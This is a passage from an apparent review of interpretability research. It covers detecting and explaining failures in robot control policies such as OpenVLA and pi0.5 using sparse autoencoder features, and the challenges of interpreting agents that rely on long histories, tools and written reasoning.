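The simplest baseline always predicted the more common outcome at each time step. The classifiers beat it early in an attempt but not later, when nearly every attempt still running was a failure. The baseline doesn't take the task into account, and OpenVLA's success rate was 12% on one task and 80% on another, so some of the classifiers' accuracy may come from recognising hard tasks.

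*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* also tried to explain failures. Its method, MIND, gives a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if the name also fits new recordings. On π0.5, a detector that used only named features had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised half as many false alarms as one that used all the activations, which had an AUROC of 0.988. The study also tested a simple timer that raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. MIND reacted 10 to 28 steps after things went wrong, compared with 49 to 158 for the timer.

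The explanations were much less reliable. A language model turned the record of active features into a short note about what had gone wrong. For OpenVLA, the notes were right about the type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a fixed rule using the same record. On a real robot, the main detectors weren't clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt within about two seconds.

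The features' names also had to be checked by intervention. In OpenVLA, forcing a feature to stay active moved the arm in the direction its name suggested for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. In π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the opposite direction, so a feature can predict a movement accurately and still move the arm the opposite way.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested which features matter to a robot's success. They looked for features whose activity changed at key moments, such as when the gripper grasps an object, and switched them off one at a time. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Switching off the features with the highest average activity lowered it only to 63.5%, and switching off random features had no effect. In the part of π0.5 that produces movements,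 switching off almost any highly active feature made the robot fail nearly every time, so the test couldn't identify features tied to particular events.

Jin and colleagues also found that the SAE at layer 16 of OpenVLA reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but the robot never succeeded when they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a set of fixed values, so small errors early in the network can change the choice and then add up over many steps. With the same replacement, π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95% of the time. To avoid damaging the policy, they added only the change caused by editing a feature to the original activations.

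### Long histories, tools and written reasoning

Most interpretability methods explain one output from one run of a network. An agent's decision may depend on something it read fifty steps earlier, on the result of a program it ran, and on several pages of its own reasoning. An attribution graph for the word "Search" might show how the model came to write that word, but not why it had decided to look for a search box. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting the graph from a direction that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request, instead of from one token, but few researchers have tried this.

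Patching is harder too, because matched pairs of runs are difficult to make. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the action their agent had chosen, it made up an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then led to different pages and could no longer be compared. Researchers can return to a saved moment in a simulator and change one thing, as Rogers and colleagues did, but they can't rewind a live website.

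Even within a single step, the agent can also find the same information in its history. In about half of the valid steps, the web agent had already used the same button or link. Corrupting the list of actions in those steps left its choice unchanged, because it could copy the name from its history. The history acts as a backup, like the backup heads in GPT-2, except that it is in the text.

Written reasoning also complicates these methods. If a model writes "the goal is to the right" and rereads it later, erasing the goal from its activations at one token may have no effect. Reading the text won't reveal anything the reasoning leaves out. To separate the effects of the text and the activations on the final action, researchers would have to change each independently and compare the results, over reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens.

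Agents whose mistakes have known causes would also help, because researchers could check explanations against those causes. Aghzal and colleagues point out that no such benchmark exists for interpreting agents. They also recommend training SAEs on records of agents at work, since features learned from ordinary text may not cover behaviors such as keeping track of a goal or committing to a strategy.
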